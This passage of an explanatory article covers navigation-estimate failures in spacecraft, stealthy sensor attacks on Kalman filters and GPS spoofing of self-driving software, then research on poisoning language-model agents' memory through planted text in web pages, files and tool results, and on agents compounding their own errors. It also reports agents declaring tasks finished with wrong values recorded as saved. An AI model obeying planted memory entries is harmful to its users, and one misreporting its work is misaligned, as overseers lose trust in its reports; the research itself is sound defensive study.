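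Dempsey and colleagues report that each sequencer behaved as expected given the wrong time, and that nobody had anticipated a burn time in the past. Boeing had cross-checks elsewhere in the software but none at this point. Flight controllers noticed the missed burn and sent commands for a manual one. Poor communications delayed some of these commands, and the sequencers did not synchronise before the burn began. The capsule fired its engines while pointing in an inefficient direction. It reached a safe orbit, but no longer had enough propellant to visit the station and return. It landed in New Mexico two days after launch.

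The flight controllers had seen a related failure in training. During a simulated return to Earth, they set the software to skip a step that would not have worked, not realising that later commands depended on that step's trigger. Without it, those commands ran immediately and put parts of the capsule into their re-entry configuration too early. The controllers had to reverse the changes by hand.

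### Testing outside the design case

Engineers should test a gate with a faulty sensor and a correct estimate, to see whether it rejects the readings, and at least once with a correct sensor and a wrong estimate, to see whether the estimate recovers. Hakuto-R would have needed the second test over the terrain it was going to cross.

The lander was originally meant to land in Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters, but ispace moved the landing site after completing the critical design review in February 2021. The company ran many landing simulations but found that they did not adequately represent the terrain on the new route. A 3-kilometre cliff was a normal part of that route, but it was far outside the conditions for which the designers had set the gate. Mehta reports in *Moon Monday #129* that ispace had tested extensively for the earlier site, but this testing could not make up for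 the inadequate simulation of the new route.

Schiaparelli's engineers also ran many simulations with randomly varied conditions, a method called *Monte Carlo analysis*, but their parachute model left out the pulsing of a parachute's area at supersonic speed. The inquiry found that this effect alone could explain the fast swinging. When NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory simulated the deployment with a more detailed model, many runs exceeded the sensor's limit. More runs of the original simulation would not have helped, because every run used the same incomplete model.

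Simulations by Schiaparelli's team had shown that the craft could rotate faster than 150 degrees per second, but the team did not study how it would behave in the worst combination of conditions. Their test bench could not feed simulated motion into the inertial unit, and after the supplier delivered the unit, nobody tested how it behaved when saturated. Tolker-Nielsen recommends adding deliberate worst-case tests to the random ones, including one that uses a simple model in which the parachute's pull varies in strength and direction. Such a test does not require predicting accurately how the parachute will move.

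Boeing and the rocket's operator simulated Starliner's launch together but ended the test when the capsule separated. Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems* quotes John Mulholland, Boeing's programme manager, as saying that running the test "a number of minutes longer" would have uncovered the clock error. Boeing had divided the mission into segments because a single run from launch to docking took more than 25 hours, but separate tests can miss an error that one segment passes to the next.

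Testing had missed a second fault for a different reason. The propulsion controller had the wrong thruster map for the service module, which the capsule discards before re-entry. This could have sent the module back into the capsule after separation. Boeing had tested the software with a simulated controller that also lacked the correct map. After the clock error, engineers looked for other faults during the flight. They found this one and used tests with the real controller to correct it before re-entry.

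### Changes on later missions

Mulholland said that Boeing would test every future Starliner mission from launch to docking and from undocking to landing. NASASpaceflight's *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (2020) reports that the joint review by NASA and Boeing eventually made 80 recommendations, 21 of them on testing and simulation. NASA and Boeing announced in June 2021 that they had completed all the resulting actions, according to AIAA's *NASA, Boeing Close Out All Actions from Starliner Review* (2021). A second uncrewed Starliner approached the space station in May 2022.

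The Schiaparelli inquiry recommended that the next ExoMars lander make full use of two inertial units and that its software be designed to cope with saturation, for example by ignoring the units' readings while the parachute opens. ESA's *Landing sideways* (2026) gives the lander's launch date as 2028 and reports that a full-scale model survived drops onto a platform tilted at 20 degrees. Those drops tested the legs and the craft's stability, so they do not show whether its software would recover from a wrong estimate of its attitude.

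Before its second Moon landing attempt, ispace modified the software and chose the approach to the landing site more carefully, Ujiie said in an interview quoted by Scientific American's *A Japanese Spacecraft Has Crash-Landed on the Moon—Again*. The lander, called Resilience, crashed on 6 June 2025. This time the rangefinder was at fault. ispace (2025) found that valid readings had arrived too late for the lander to slow down, and ruled out the guidance software as the cause. According to Payload's *ispace blames faulty hardware for failed lunar landing*, the last data showed the lander at an altitude of 193 metres and a speed of 42 metres per second, less than five seconds from the ground at that speed. The company decided to reselect its landing sensors, expand its tests and bring in outside experts to review the work.

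## Attackers who shift the estimate too slowly to trigger an alarm

Hakuto-R's software rejected a correct reading because it was too far from the estimate. The same kind of test accepts a wrong reading that is close enough, so an attacker who can alter a sensor's readings can start with a tiny error and increase it gradually. Each accepted reading shifts the estimate toward the false value, so the next false reading looks normal too.

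Suppose a parked vehicle's filter has a gain of 0.1, so each reading moves the position estimate by a tenth of the innovation. The filter raises an alarm if the innovation exceeds 3 metres. An attacker shifts the reading by a further 0.1 metres at every step. Leaving out sensor noise, the innovation changes like this:

next innovation = 0.9 × innovation + 0.1

The filter's correction removes a tenth of the innovation, and the attacker adds 0.1 metres. The two balance when the innovation is 1 metre, which is a third of the alarm threshold.

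| Step | False shift in the reading | Innovation | Error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 m | 0.10 m | 0.01 m |
| 10 | 1 m | 0.65 m | 0.4 m |
| 100 | 10 m | 1.00 m | 9.1 m |
| 1,000 | 100 m | 1.00 m | 99.1 m |

A push of d metres per step makes the innovation settle at d divided by the gain, so any push slower than 0.3 metres per step keeps the innovation below this threshold. A tighter threshold forces the attacker to push more slowly but also rejects more genuine readings. If the filter also estimates velocity and has no other evidence about it, it will treat a steady push as real movement, and the innovation will fall towards zero.

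Even without an attacker, an ageing sensor whose calibration slips by 0.1 metres per step produces exactly the numbers in the table, so the agent cannot tell from the innovations whether the cause is sabotage or wear.

### Adding up small deviations

An innovation of 1 metre is unremarkable once, but not a hundred times in a row in the same direction. Without an attack, a Kalman filter's innovations average zero and are independent of each other, as *Quickest Bayesian and non-Bayesian detection of false data injection attack* (2020) notes. A *cumulative-sum test* uses this by keeping a running total:

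new sum = max(0, old sum + innovation − allowance)

The allowance stops ordinary noise from building up in the sum, and the test raises an alarm when the sum passes a limit. A second sum detects errors in the opposite direction. With an allowance of 0.5 metres and a limit of 5, the sum in the example passes the limit at step 25, when the estimate is 1.7 metres off. The threshold on single innovations would never have raised an alarm.

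An attacker who knows the allowance can push more slowly. At 0.04 metres per step the innovation settles at 0.4 metres, the sum stays at zero, and the estimate still moves about 40 metres in 1,000 steps. Real noise helps the defender somewhat, because it lifts the sum over the limit more often during a push than without one. But the slower the push, the harder it is to tell these alarms from false ones. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (2026) finds a similar trade-off for another detector. The paper's condition for guaranteed robustness suggests accepting false alarms in normal operation.

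The cumulative sum is a quickest-detection test, designed to minimise the delay before an alarm for a given rate of false alarms. The usual alternative, a chi-squared test, adds up squared innovations over a fixed window. Squaring discards direction, so ten equal errors to the left give the same total as five to the left and five to the right. For a network of sensors tracking a shared process, *Quickest Detection of False Data Injection Attack in Distributed Process Tracking* (2024) reports that its quickest-detection tests outperformed the chi-squared test.

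### False readings that no test can detect

If someone sets every clock in a house forward by ten minutes, comparing the clocks reveals nothing. The same problem occurs in power grids, where a control centre estimates the voltages across the network from many measurements taken at once. Let x̂ be the estimated state, z the measurements, and H the table of numbers that converts a state into the measurements it should produce. The centre looks for bad data in the differences z − Hx̂. If an attacker adds Hc to the measurements, the estimate shifts by c, and

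(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The differences are the same as before, so no test on them can detect the attack. *Cyberattack Detection in Intelligent Grids Using Non-linear Filtering* (2018) points out that there are infinitely many attacks of this form. But the attacker needs to know H and control every measurement that Hc changes.

False readings are harder to hide from a monitor that follows the system over time, because they must also change as the real system's readings would. But *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks* (2011) shows that, in a model without noise, an attack is undetectable if the readings match those an unattacked system would produce from a different starting state. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2012) proves similar limits for a broader class of systems and presents undetectable attacks on models of power and water networks.

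How far an undetected attacker can move the estimate depends on the system. Mo and Sinopoli (2010), in *False data injection attacks in control systems*, analysed a linear system with Gaussian noise, a Kalman filter and a failure detector, in which the attacker controls some of the sensors. According to Khazraei and Pajic (2020), in *Attack-Resilient State Estimation with Intermittent Data Authentication*, the error in such a system can grow without limit only if the system is unstable, meaning that small deviations grow unless something corrects them. *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2022) states that, for linear systems, the attacker must also control all the sensors that register some particular unstable motion.

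A deviation in a vehicle's position neither grows nor shrinks by itself. The slow push shows that even in this borderline case, an attacker can make the error grow steadily. *Peak Bounds* therefore guarantees a limit only if deviations die out. Suppose a filter tracks a temperature that loses a tenth of any deviation from normal at each step. The filter's predictions also shrink the error the attacker introduces by a tenth at each step. With a gain of 0.1 and a threshold of 3 degrees, the attacker could never move the estimate by more than 3 degrees.

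Khazraei and Pajic study a different estimator, which recalculates the state from a window of recent readings, and find that its error can grow without limit even if the system is stable. Their attacker knows the system, the detector and the times of any security checks. They also find that, with a suitable detector, occasional cryptographically authenticated readings from some sensors are enough to defend against the attack. In the parked vehicle, one true reading after 1,000 steps would produce an innovation of 99 metres. However, authentication proves only that nobody altered the message after the sensor sent it, so it does not help if the attacker deceives the sensor itself.

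### False GPS signals and self-driving software

An attacker can deceive a GPS receiver by transmitting fake satellite signals, which is called *spoofing*. Many engineers believed self-driving cars would be protected because they combine GPS with other sensors. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) tested that belief on the positioning software in Baidu's self-driving system, Apollo. The software's published error was about 5 centimetres. Its Kalman filter combined GPS, an inertial unit, and positions from matching laser scans to a detailed map. The filter discarded or limited readings that failed a chi-squared test, which is equivalent to a limit on the normalised innovation squared.

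Shen and colleagues first searched for the largest sideways error that false GPS readings could cause in ten seconds. In a simulated drive without sensor noise, it was under 8 centimetres. In a recording of a real drive, 76% of the ten-second windows stayed below the 0.9 metres needed to leave a local road, but 14% exceeded 2 metres. In those 14%, the error grew exponentially because the laser positions, though correct, had begun to fail the chi-squared test. The software rejected them, as Hakuto-R's software had rejected its correct sensor, and relied on the false GPS readings.

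This "take-over effect" mostly occurred when the filter and the laser positioning were less certain than usual. An attacker cannot see or create these periods, so Shen and colleagues designed the FusionRipper attack to wait for one and exploit it. The attack assumes a vehicle that follows the target and precisely measures the target's position. When the target's position estimate shifts right, the car steers left to compensate and leaves its lane on the left.

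The researchers tested FusionRipper on six recordings of real drives, one from Apollo and five from a Korean dataset, starting an attack at every possible moment in each. An attack could last up to two minutes, and it succeeded if the estimate moved far enough to put the car off the road or into the opposite lane. On local roads, reaching the opposite lane took a shift of 2.4 metres.

| Test | Off the road | Into the opposite lane |
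|---|---|---|
| Best settings for each recording, six recordings | at least 97% | at least 91.3% |
| Settings chosen on other recordings, average of five | 84.2% | 80.7% |
| Best settings with the car's steering modelled, one recording | 97.0% | 93.9% |
| Random false positions, one recording | 3.7% | 0.2% |

Successful attacks took less than 35 seconds on average. The figures in the top row favour the attacker, because Shen and colleagues tried many settings on each recording and reported the best. The second row is closer to what an attacker could expect. In a simulator running the whole Apollo system, the car hit a road barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in the other.

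Nobody tested the attack on a real car, because of the cost and the legal restrictions on GPS spoofing. Apollo's was the only production-grade software available for the study. The attack also worked on two other filters, but they were so inaccurate that random false positions usually worked too. The results therefore establish a weakness in one system as it stood in 2020, but not how many cars share it.

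Shen and colleagues suggested a defence that checks the car's position against the lane markings seen by its camera. At the time, Apollo used lane detection only to calibrate cameras. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023) takes up their suggestion. A cumulative-sum test relies on small disagreements to detect the error, whereas an independent sensor can show the full error at once. If the estimate puts the car in the middle of its lane and the camera shows it 0.9 metres to one side, something is wrong, however slowly the error grew. The comparison has to be made outside the filter, or a take-over could lead the filter to reject the camera as well.

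Lane detection is an imperfect check because markings wear away, cars change lanes on purpose, and researchers have also attacked lane cameras. Even if the car detected every attack, it would still have no position it could trust, and stopping in the middle of a highway is dangerous. The car can't rely on integrity monitoring either, because spoofing can defeat it.

### Planted entries in an agent's memory

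A language-model agent can acquire a false record in a single step. An attacker puts text in a web page, email or file, and the agent reads it during ordinary work and saves part of it to memory. In a later session, the agent reads the entry as its own record and doesn't see the document it came from. The entry might be a false claim that the user always wants exported files sent to a certain address.

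*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It inserted an attack into documents such as news articles, legal filings and code, using 700 combinations of document and false memory. Some false memories were meant to change how the model talked to the user, and others to change its actions. The paper then checked, in new sessions without the document, whether the memory resurfaced and affected the model. The table gives the range across the six models when each model wrote its own memories and a separate model chose which ones to retrieve.

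| Stage | Conversation | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Model saves the false memory | 64–99.8% | 6.5–97% |
| Memory resurfaces in a related task | 90–95% | 94–98% |
| Model follows it once it has resurfaced | 42–85% | 60–89% |
| All three, related task | 41–74% | 3–66% |
| All three, unrelated task | 0–1% | 0–5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the hardest to attack, saving only 6.5% of the false memories about actions. But in a manual test on the public web interfaces, both ChatGPT and Claude saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, although Pulipaka and colleagues had picked these cases from attacks that had already worked.

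Warnings in the model's standing instructions helped, but less so once the attacker adapted. An optimised warning reduced the share of false conversational memories saved by Kimi-K2.6 from 95% to 6.2%, but a revised attack raised it to 64.6%. Detectors that read a model's internal activations did better. Given one tampered document and one clean one, the best single-layer detector for each model ranked the tampered one as more suspicious 93–99% of the time. These detectors need access to the model's internals, which users of commercial models do not have.

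A planted entry can also multiply. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) added one malicious instruction to one tool result and followed it through later sessions with five memory systems. An agent that acted on the instruction might record the action, creating a new entry with the same content. When the researchers tuned the instruction to each memory system, 37–63% of the later sessions that retrieved planted content retrieved at least one such copy. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching entries can make the instruction look like an established requirement.

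### Does a full memory protect the agent?

Some critics think that attack studies make the attacker's job too easy. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier attack that tries to make a medical records agent return one patient's data when a user asks about another. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded 62% of the time when the memory started empty, but only 6.67% when it already held six genuine entries, two of them about the same patient. The agent retrieved only three memories, so the planted entries had to compete with the genuine ones. When it retrieved ten, the success rate rose to 38%. The test used one pair of patients and one question, so the exact figures may not carry over to other tasks.

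*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) similarly criticizes another attack because it works only if the agent stores the same text hundreds of times. A memory system that removes duplicates would stop the attack.

MemoryDojo supports the critics in part. With tuned instructions and an initially empty memory, agents carried out the attacker's aim in 9–46% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. The range fell to 0–5% in a harder test, where the memory already held about 50 conversations and the tasks came from four different domains. Even a low rate per task can affect many users. With one system, Memora, the attack succeeded at least once in 45% of the runs of the harder test.

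A large memory gives much less protection if the planted entry closely matches a question the agent will face. For each of 120 questions, Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, added three false statements to a memory of about 250 conversational exchanges. The statements contained no instructions. One gave the wrong number of playlists in the user's music account. The false statements made up 1.2% of the stored material, but the agent's accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. The attacker knew the questions in advance, which is realistic for an assistant with a narrow purpose but less so for a general one.

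### Recording where each entry came from

Karunanidhi's memory system screened every entry before storing it. The screen caught 83% of hidden instructions in a separate test, but none of the 360 false statements. It would have needed outside evidence to catch a wrong number, because a sentence containing one looks the same as a correct sentence.

Asking a model how much it trusts an entry is also unreliable. When Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues tried this, GPT-4o-mini rejected all 23 entries it assessed, and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave perfect trust scores to 82 entries, 54 of which were malicious.

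A *provenance record* instead shows where an entry came from. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) stores each memory with the identity of the agent that created it, that agent's trust score at the time, the channel the memory arrived through, and a list of later changes. The system can then favour what the user said over text from a web page without judging either statement. In tests reported in *Forget to Improve* (2026), malicious entries succeeded about 80% of the time without a provenance check and never with one. This result depends on correct origin labels, and forged ones weakened the protection.

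Even correct labels are hard to use well. Karunanidhi's system ranks entries by adding a weighted score for similarity to the question and a weighted score for trust. The trust scores of the user's conversations and of outside material differ by 0.7, so an outside entry ranks higher if its advantage in similarity exceeds

0.7 × trust weight / similarity weight

With the original weights of 0.15 and 0.60, this margin was 0.175. The false statements had an advantage of 0.32 because they repeated the wording of the questions, and the ranking made no significant difference. Weights of 0.35 and 0.45 raised the margin to 0.54 and accuracy from 30% to 47.5%. But when Karunanidhi removed the false statements and labelled the true answers as outside material, the same weights cut accuracy from 86% to 4% because the ranking hid every true answer. Karunanidhi proposes limiting the share of retrieved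 entries that can come from outside sources, but has not tested this.

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that labels can also get lost when models paraphrase and combine what they read. Karunanidhi cites *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) for the argument that an attacker can exploit this by having the agent summarise untrusted text, so that the summary appears to come from the agent. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) therefore tracks the original source through each intermediate step. *PerMIT* (2026) never changes an entry's label. It saves a separate, trusted copy of untrusted text only after showing the text to the user, who must confirm it.

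As with the ageing sensor, a wrong memory entry may not come from an attacker, and *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* treats planted entries separately from errors that memory systems create on their own. Provenance can help trace either kind. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding* recommends version histories, expiry dates and a way to restore earlier versions, because most current defences check an entry only when the agent writes it. Deleting a wrong entry may not be enough, since the agent may already have used it to write others.

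## A language model keeping a running total

A language-model agent can corrupt its own record without an attacker by making a mistake, reading it back as its own earlier answer, and continuing from there. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied this with a simple task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. The model gets a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn it receives one word, looks up the value, adds it to a running total and replies with the new total. It gets no feedback on whether the total is right.

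The researchers choose the words and keep the dictionary in the context, so the model doesn't need to plan or use outside knowledge. The task is like dead reckoning because the model calculates each new total from the previous one.

### New errors and inherited errors

The sample prompt includes the words "alarm" (88), "coach" (−31), "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32). Suppose a model receives them in that order and makes one mistake, on the second word.

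| Word | Value | True total | Model's answer | Correct update? | No mistakes so far? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| alarm | 88 | 88 | 88 | Yes | Yes |
| coach | −31 | 57 | 47 | No | No |
| doubt | −64 | −7 | −17 | Yes | No |
| cable | −32 | −39 | −49 | Yes | No |

*Task accuracy* at a given turn is the share of runs with no mistake up to that point. *Turn accuracy* is the share of runs in which the model updated its previous total correctly, whether or not that previous total was right. In the table, the last three answers are all wrong by 10 because of one mistake, which turn accuracy counts only at the turn where it happens. If turn accuracy falls as runs go on, the model is making new mistakes more often. Comparing its answers with the true total could not show this.

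### How far a constant accuracy would go

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never corrects a mistake. The chance of completing H steps without an error is p multiplied by itself H times. To find the length at which this chance equals a chosen success rate s, set

p^H = s

and take logarithms of both sides, which gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

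| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When p is close to 1, cutting the error rate tenfold makes the task length about ten times greater. Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that progress that looks negligible on short tests can matter a great deal on long tasks.

The models tested did much worse than a steady 99%. Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), was almost always right on the first turn, but its task accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns. Its turn accuracy declined as the runs went on, though a constant turn accuracy of about 95.5% would have produced the same result.

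The first turn is also easier than the rest, because the total starts at zero and the model only has to look up a number. Later totals are usually larger, which makes the addition harder. In separate tests, models were nearly perfect at looking up values and at adding pairs of numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they were given the numbers and only had to keep the total, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. A minority of the errors were replies in the wrong format, which made up around 10% of samples in most cases.

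### Editing the history

Turn accuracy might decline because the context gets longer or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. In an ordinary run, these happen together. Sinha and colleagues separated them by replacing the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format. They chose what share of these answers would be wrong and measured turn accuracy at turn 100. All the histories were the same length, so length could not explain a difference in accuracy between histories with errors and those without.

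Both causes mattered. With a fully correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, though larger models lost less. Three of the largest, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B, were nearly perfect, but even their accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. The researchers use the term *self-conditioning* for a model's tendency to make more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors. They suggest that this happens because models are trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and a long list of wrong answers is likely to continue with another wrong answer.

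A language model's running total is worse than ordinary dead reckoning because the model's past errors make new ones more likely. A robot whose position estimate is 5 metres off still counts its next wheel turn just as accurately.

Self-conditioning affects how quickly errors accumulate after the first mistake, but it cannot explain the first mistake itself. Task accuracy counts only runs with no mistakes so far, so their histories contain no errors for the model to imitate. Qwen3-32B's fall below 50% within 15 turns must therefore have other causes, such as the longer context or the harder sums.

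### Reasoning before answering

The effect disappeared in the "thinking" versions of Qwen3, which were trained with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. One is that reinforcement learning rewards correct answers rather than likely continuations. The other is that the software removed each turn's reasoning from the context before the next turn, which may have led the model to treat each turn separately. The reasoning that the researchers inspected did not refer to earlier answers. All the words were still in the context, so a model could in principle have added up the whole list again instead of relying on a wrong total.

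Other remedies worked less well:

- Telling Gemma 3 models to think step by step did not remove self-conditioning. This test is harder to interpret, because the researchers had to write artificial reasoning for the earlier turns as well as artificial answers.
- Telling models to recheck the total on every turn helped Gemma 3 at first, but the extra text filled the context sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the recheck itself.
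- Keeping only the most recent turns in the context let Gemma 3 12B continue for longer. It hides old mistakes without undoing them, so if the latest total is off by 10, the next one will be too. It also works only because the latest total is all the model needs.

A further test measured how many words a model could add up in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps. The scores are from 2025, and newer models have since replaced all four.

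The researchers read annotated records of failed runs to see whether agents have the same problem in more realistic tasks. They judged that about 20% of failures in GAIA (general research questions), 48% in ALFWorld (simulated household chores) and 33% in WebShop (online shopping) resembled self-conditioning. Without an edited history for comparison, these records cannot show that the earlier mistakes caused the later ones.

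### Tests on other tasks in 2026

Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) found in *Pigeonholing* that wrong answers in the history also hurt models on tasks without a running total. They placed an incorrect answer in the model's earlier turns and then posed the same problem again. Across GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, they report performance drops of 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding. Performance dropped by at least another 14% as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five. Training smaller models on conversations with deliberate mistakes improved their results under these conditions by 43–60% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, so training can at least partly correct the weakness.

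An error can also persist without causing new ones. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, number each record in a ledger. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. In 20 new runs, at about step 100, Serval changed the number in the model's latest answer to 10 more than the true count. The model continued from the false number in every run and never corrected it. Each later update was right, so turn accuracy would have been perfect even though every later count was wrong.

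Counting was more reliable than keeping the running total, probably because adding one is easier than looking up a value and adding a two-digit number. But when Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before every record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs of 400 steps.

Reminding the model of the true count before each message fixed both problems. All 20 runs with the false number returned to the correct count within two steps. With the irrelevant text, 15 of 20 shorter runs went wrong without the reminder and none with it. Neutral text of the same length as the reminder did not help. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. Of 15 runs that received one, four stayed correct to the end, four recovered and later went wrong again, and five never recovered. In the other two, the correction lasted only briefly or came too near the end to judge. The reminders came from the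 experimenter, who knew the true count, and a working agent would need another reliable source.

In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) show that a model can carry an exact state much further than the early running-total results suggest. They had OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard function that turns a text into a 32-character code. The calculation took 196 tool calls, and the model had to pass four large numbers correctly from one call to the next, because a single mistake makes the final code wrong.

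At 99% accuracy per call, about 14% of runs would succeed. With one provider's servers, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a code got it right, which corresponds to about 99.75% accuracy per call. Another 71 runs produced no code. Some of these were abandoned development runs, but others looped or stopped early, so 21 out of 34 overstates the model's reliability.

Pai and Xian compared each run with the correct calculation to find where it first went wrong. They then inserted that one slip into an otherwise correct calculation to see how it alone would have changed the result. None of the errors came from the tools. The most common new error was putting the four numbers in the wrong order for the next round. In seven long runs, the model skipped from round 39 to round 48 and then finished as though it had done all 64 rounds, so its estimate of its progress was also wrong. When a second model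 did the arithmetic, correcting all of that model's mistakes did not fix a run if the first model had already passed on a wrong number.

The success rate also collapsed when the model's earlier reasoning was not kept in its context. This seems to conflict with the running-total experiment, where the thinking models did well even though the software had removed their earlier reasoning. The difference may come from training, since Qwen3 had learned to reason without seeing its earlier reasoning. Moving gpt-oss's reasoning word for word into its ordinary replies did not help. Those runs usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls, so the model apparently needed its reasoning in a particular format.

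### A clean history and an uncorrected mistake

If past errors cause new ones, one remedy is to delete them from the history. This works in the running-total task because the history is the whole state, so correcting the last total corrects everything. If an agent has saved a wrong value to a database, that value has to be corrected separately, because editing the history does not change the database.

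Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, using a planning task where agents look up values and save them in a grid. They took 319 runs in which an agent had saved a wrong value, froze each one two-thirds of the way through, edited the history, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. They then measured the share of the next few unfinished entries that ended up correct.

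| Change to the history | Entries correct |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Neutral note with no useful information | 51% |
| Note that points out the error and gives the correct value | 66% |
| Record rewritten as if the agent had saved the correct value | 44% |

The last two histories both contained the correct value, but the models did worse with the rewritten one than with no edit. One explanation is that models do not revisit entries marked as done. This cannot fully explain the result, because the rewritten record hurt performance more on the other entries than on the one it concerned. The truthful note also indicated that work remained, so it may not have helped only because it was true.

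In a second experiment, with simulated everyday apps, Pakhomov and colleagues varied whether a database update had taken effect and whether the agent's record contained a report that it had. The report cut task completion from 45% to 28% when the update was missing, and raised it from 38% to 49% when the update was present. At their chosen confidence level, the report's effect depended on the state of the database in six of the eight models they tested.

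Such mismatches also arose without any editing. Agents declared the planning task finished in 1,074 of the original runs. In 393 of those, the grid contained a wrong value that the agent's record showed as successfully saved.

### Whether models notice the edits

Edited histories are a fair test only if a model treats the inserted text as it would treat its own. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between pairs such as indie games and blockbuster games, then inserted text in which the model appeared to prefer the other option. When asked directly, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9–35% of these insertions, depending on their type, and never misidentified its own text as inserted. With the most helpful prompting, it identified 95% of insertions into its reasoning.

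Models rarely mentioned, without being asked, that their replies had been edited. In a separate test on 14 models, Wang and colleagues replaced earlier replies in ordinary conversations and asked the models to continue. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever remarked on the replacement. But a model can react to an edit without mentioning it. When the inserted text was a complete earlier reply, Opus 4.5 went back to its usual preference in 28% of cases while still saying that the reply was its own.

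*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar split inside older open models. The models predicted the next word with more certainty when reading their own text than when reading another model's, even when nobody asked who wrote it. When one model had to report whether its answer contained inserted text, it used a separate internal mechanism.

Experimenters therefore cannot assume that a model missed an edit just because it did not object. Writing style is one of the main clues to an edit. The running-total answers were bare numbers with almost no style to recognise, but the errors themselves could be a clue. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim successful coding runs as their own than failed ones. A model might react differently to a history full of inserted mistakes than to its own mistakes, so the edited-history results may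 not give the exact size of the effect in ordinary use.

### Comparing a written state with the facts

A running total is a single number, but most agents have to keep track of many facts. Singh (2026), in *State Drift in Language-Conditioned Autonomous Agents*, proposes a measure for this. The agent writes a summary of its situation and updates it at every step. A program extracts the facts from the summary and compares them with the true state:

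D = facts missing or wrong in the summary / facts in the true state

If the true state has four facts and the summary wrongly lists a used-up resource as available, D is 0.25. The cumulative drift is the sum of D over all steps. Unlike turn accuracy, D does not separate new errors from inherited ones, so one wrong fact that the agent never corrects adds to the total at every step. D also counts a missing fact the same as a wrong one.

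Singh tested an agent on two text-based tasks, one with subtasks to complete in order and one with resources that could run out unseen. In both, the agent's summary of its state diverged from the true state early and did not recover. The agent's reasoning still looked coherent, and giving it a longer context made no difference. Singh concludes that drift is a structural weakness of keeping state in ordinary language and is enough to make a task fail.

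The evidence is too limited for such broad conclusions. All the runs used Gemma 2B, a small model with about 2 billion parameters, and lasted about 15 steps. In such short runs, even the smaller context may have held everything relevant. Singh attributes the drift to changes in the environment that the agent never observed, and a longer context can't supply that missing information. The *Royal Majesty*'s receiver likewise had no information about the current. An agent that wrote its state as a table of numbers would also have missed the changes in its environment, so the results don't show that using language caused the drift.

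The cumulative drift was about 2.75 in the first task and 5 in the second. If one fact in four were wrong for 11 steps, the total would also be 2.75, so the first result could come from a single missed change rather than the gradual build-up that Singh describes. The measure of coherence was the length of the reasoning text, which stayed at around 60 tokens (words or parts of words) per step, but incoherent text can be just as long.

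Every run failed, so there were no successes to compare with. A 2-billion-parameter model might have failed these tasks even with an accurate summary. An experimenter could test this by replacing the agent's summary with a correct one partway through a run and seeing whether the agent then finishes the task.

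## Agents misled by their own notes in a Pokémon game and a simulated business

In many of the running-total tests, researchers planted the errors, but agents that work for weeks can also make errors of their own. These agents rely on summaries, goals and notes from earlier in the run, and a mistake in any of them can misdirect the agent for hours. This happened in 2025 to a model playing Pokémon. Models running a simulated business also acted on false beliefs about their own situation, some of which they had written down.

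### How Gemini played Pokémon

Pokémon Blue is a Game Boy game in which the player explores a fictional region, trains creatures and fights a series of opponents, ending with the Champion. Joel Zhang, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, built a harness that let Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model play it on a live stream. Google's technical report on the model, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), describes the harness in an appendix.

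On each turn, the model received a screenshot and a text description of the game, including the player's position and team, and replied with a sequence of button presses. The harness took the text from the game's memory because the model had trouble reading the screen. When Zhang removed the screenshots for part of the run, the model played about as well.

The context also held a record of the game so far:

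| Part of the record | Where it came from | When it changed |
|---|---|---|
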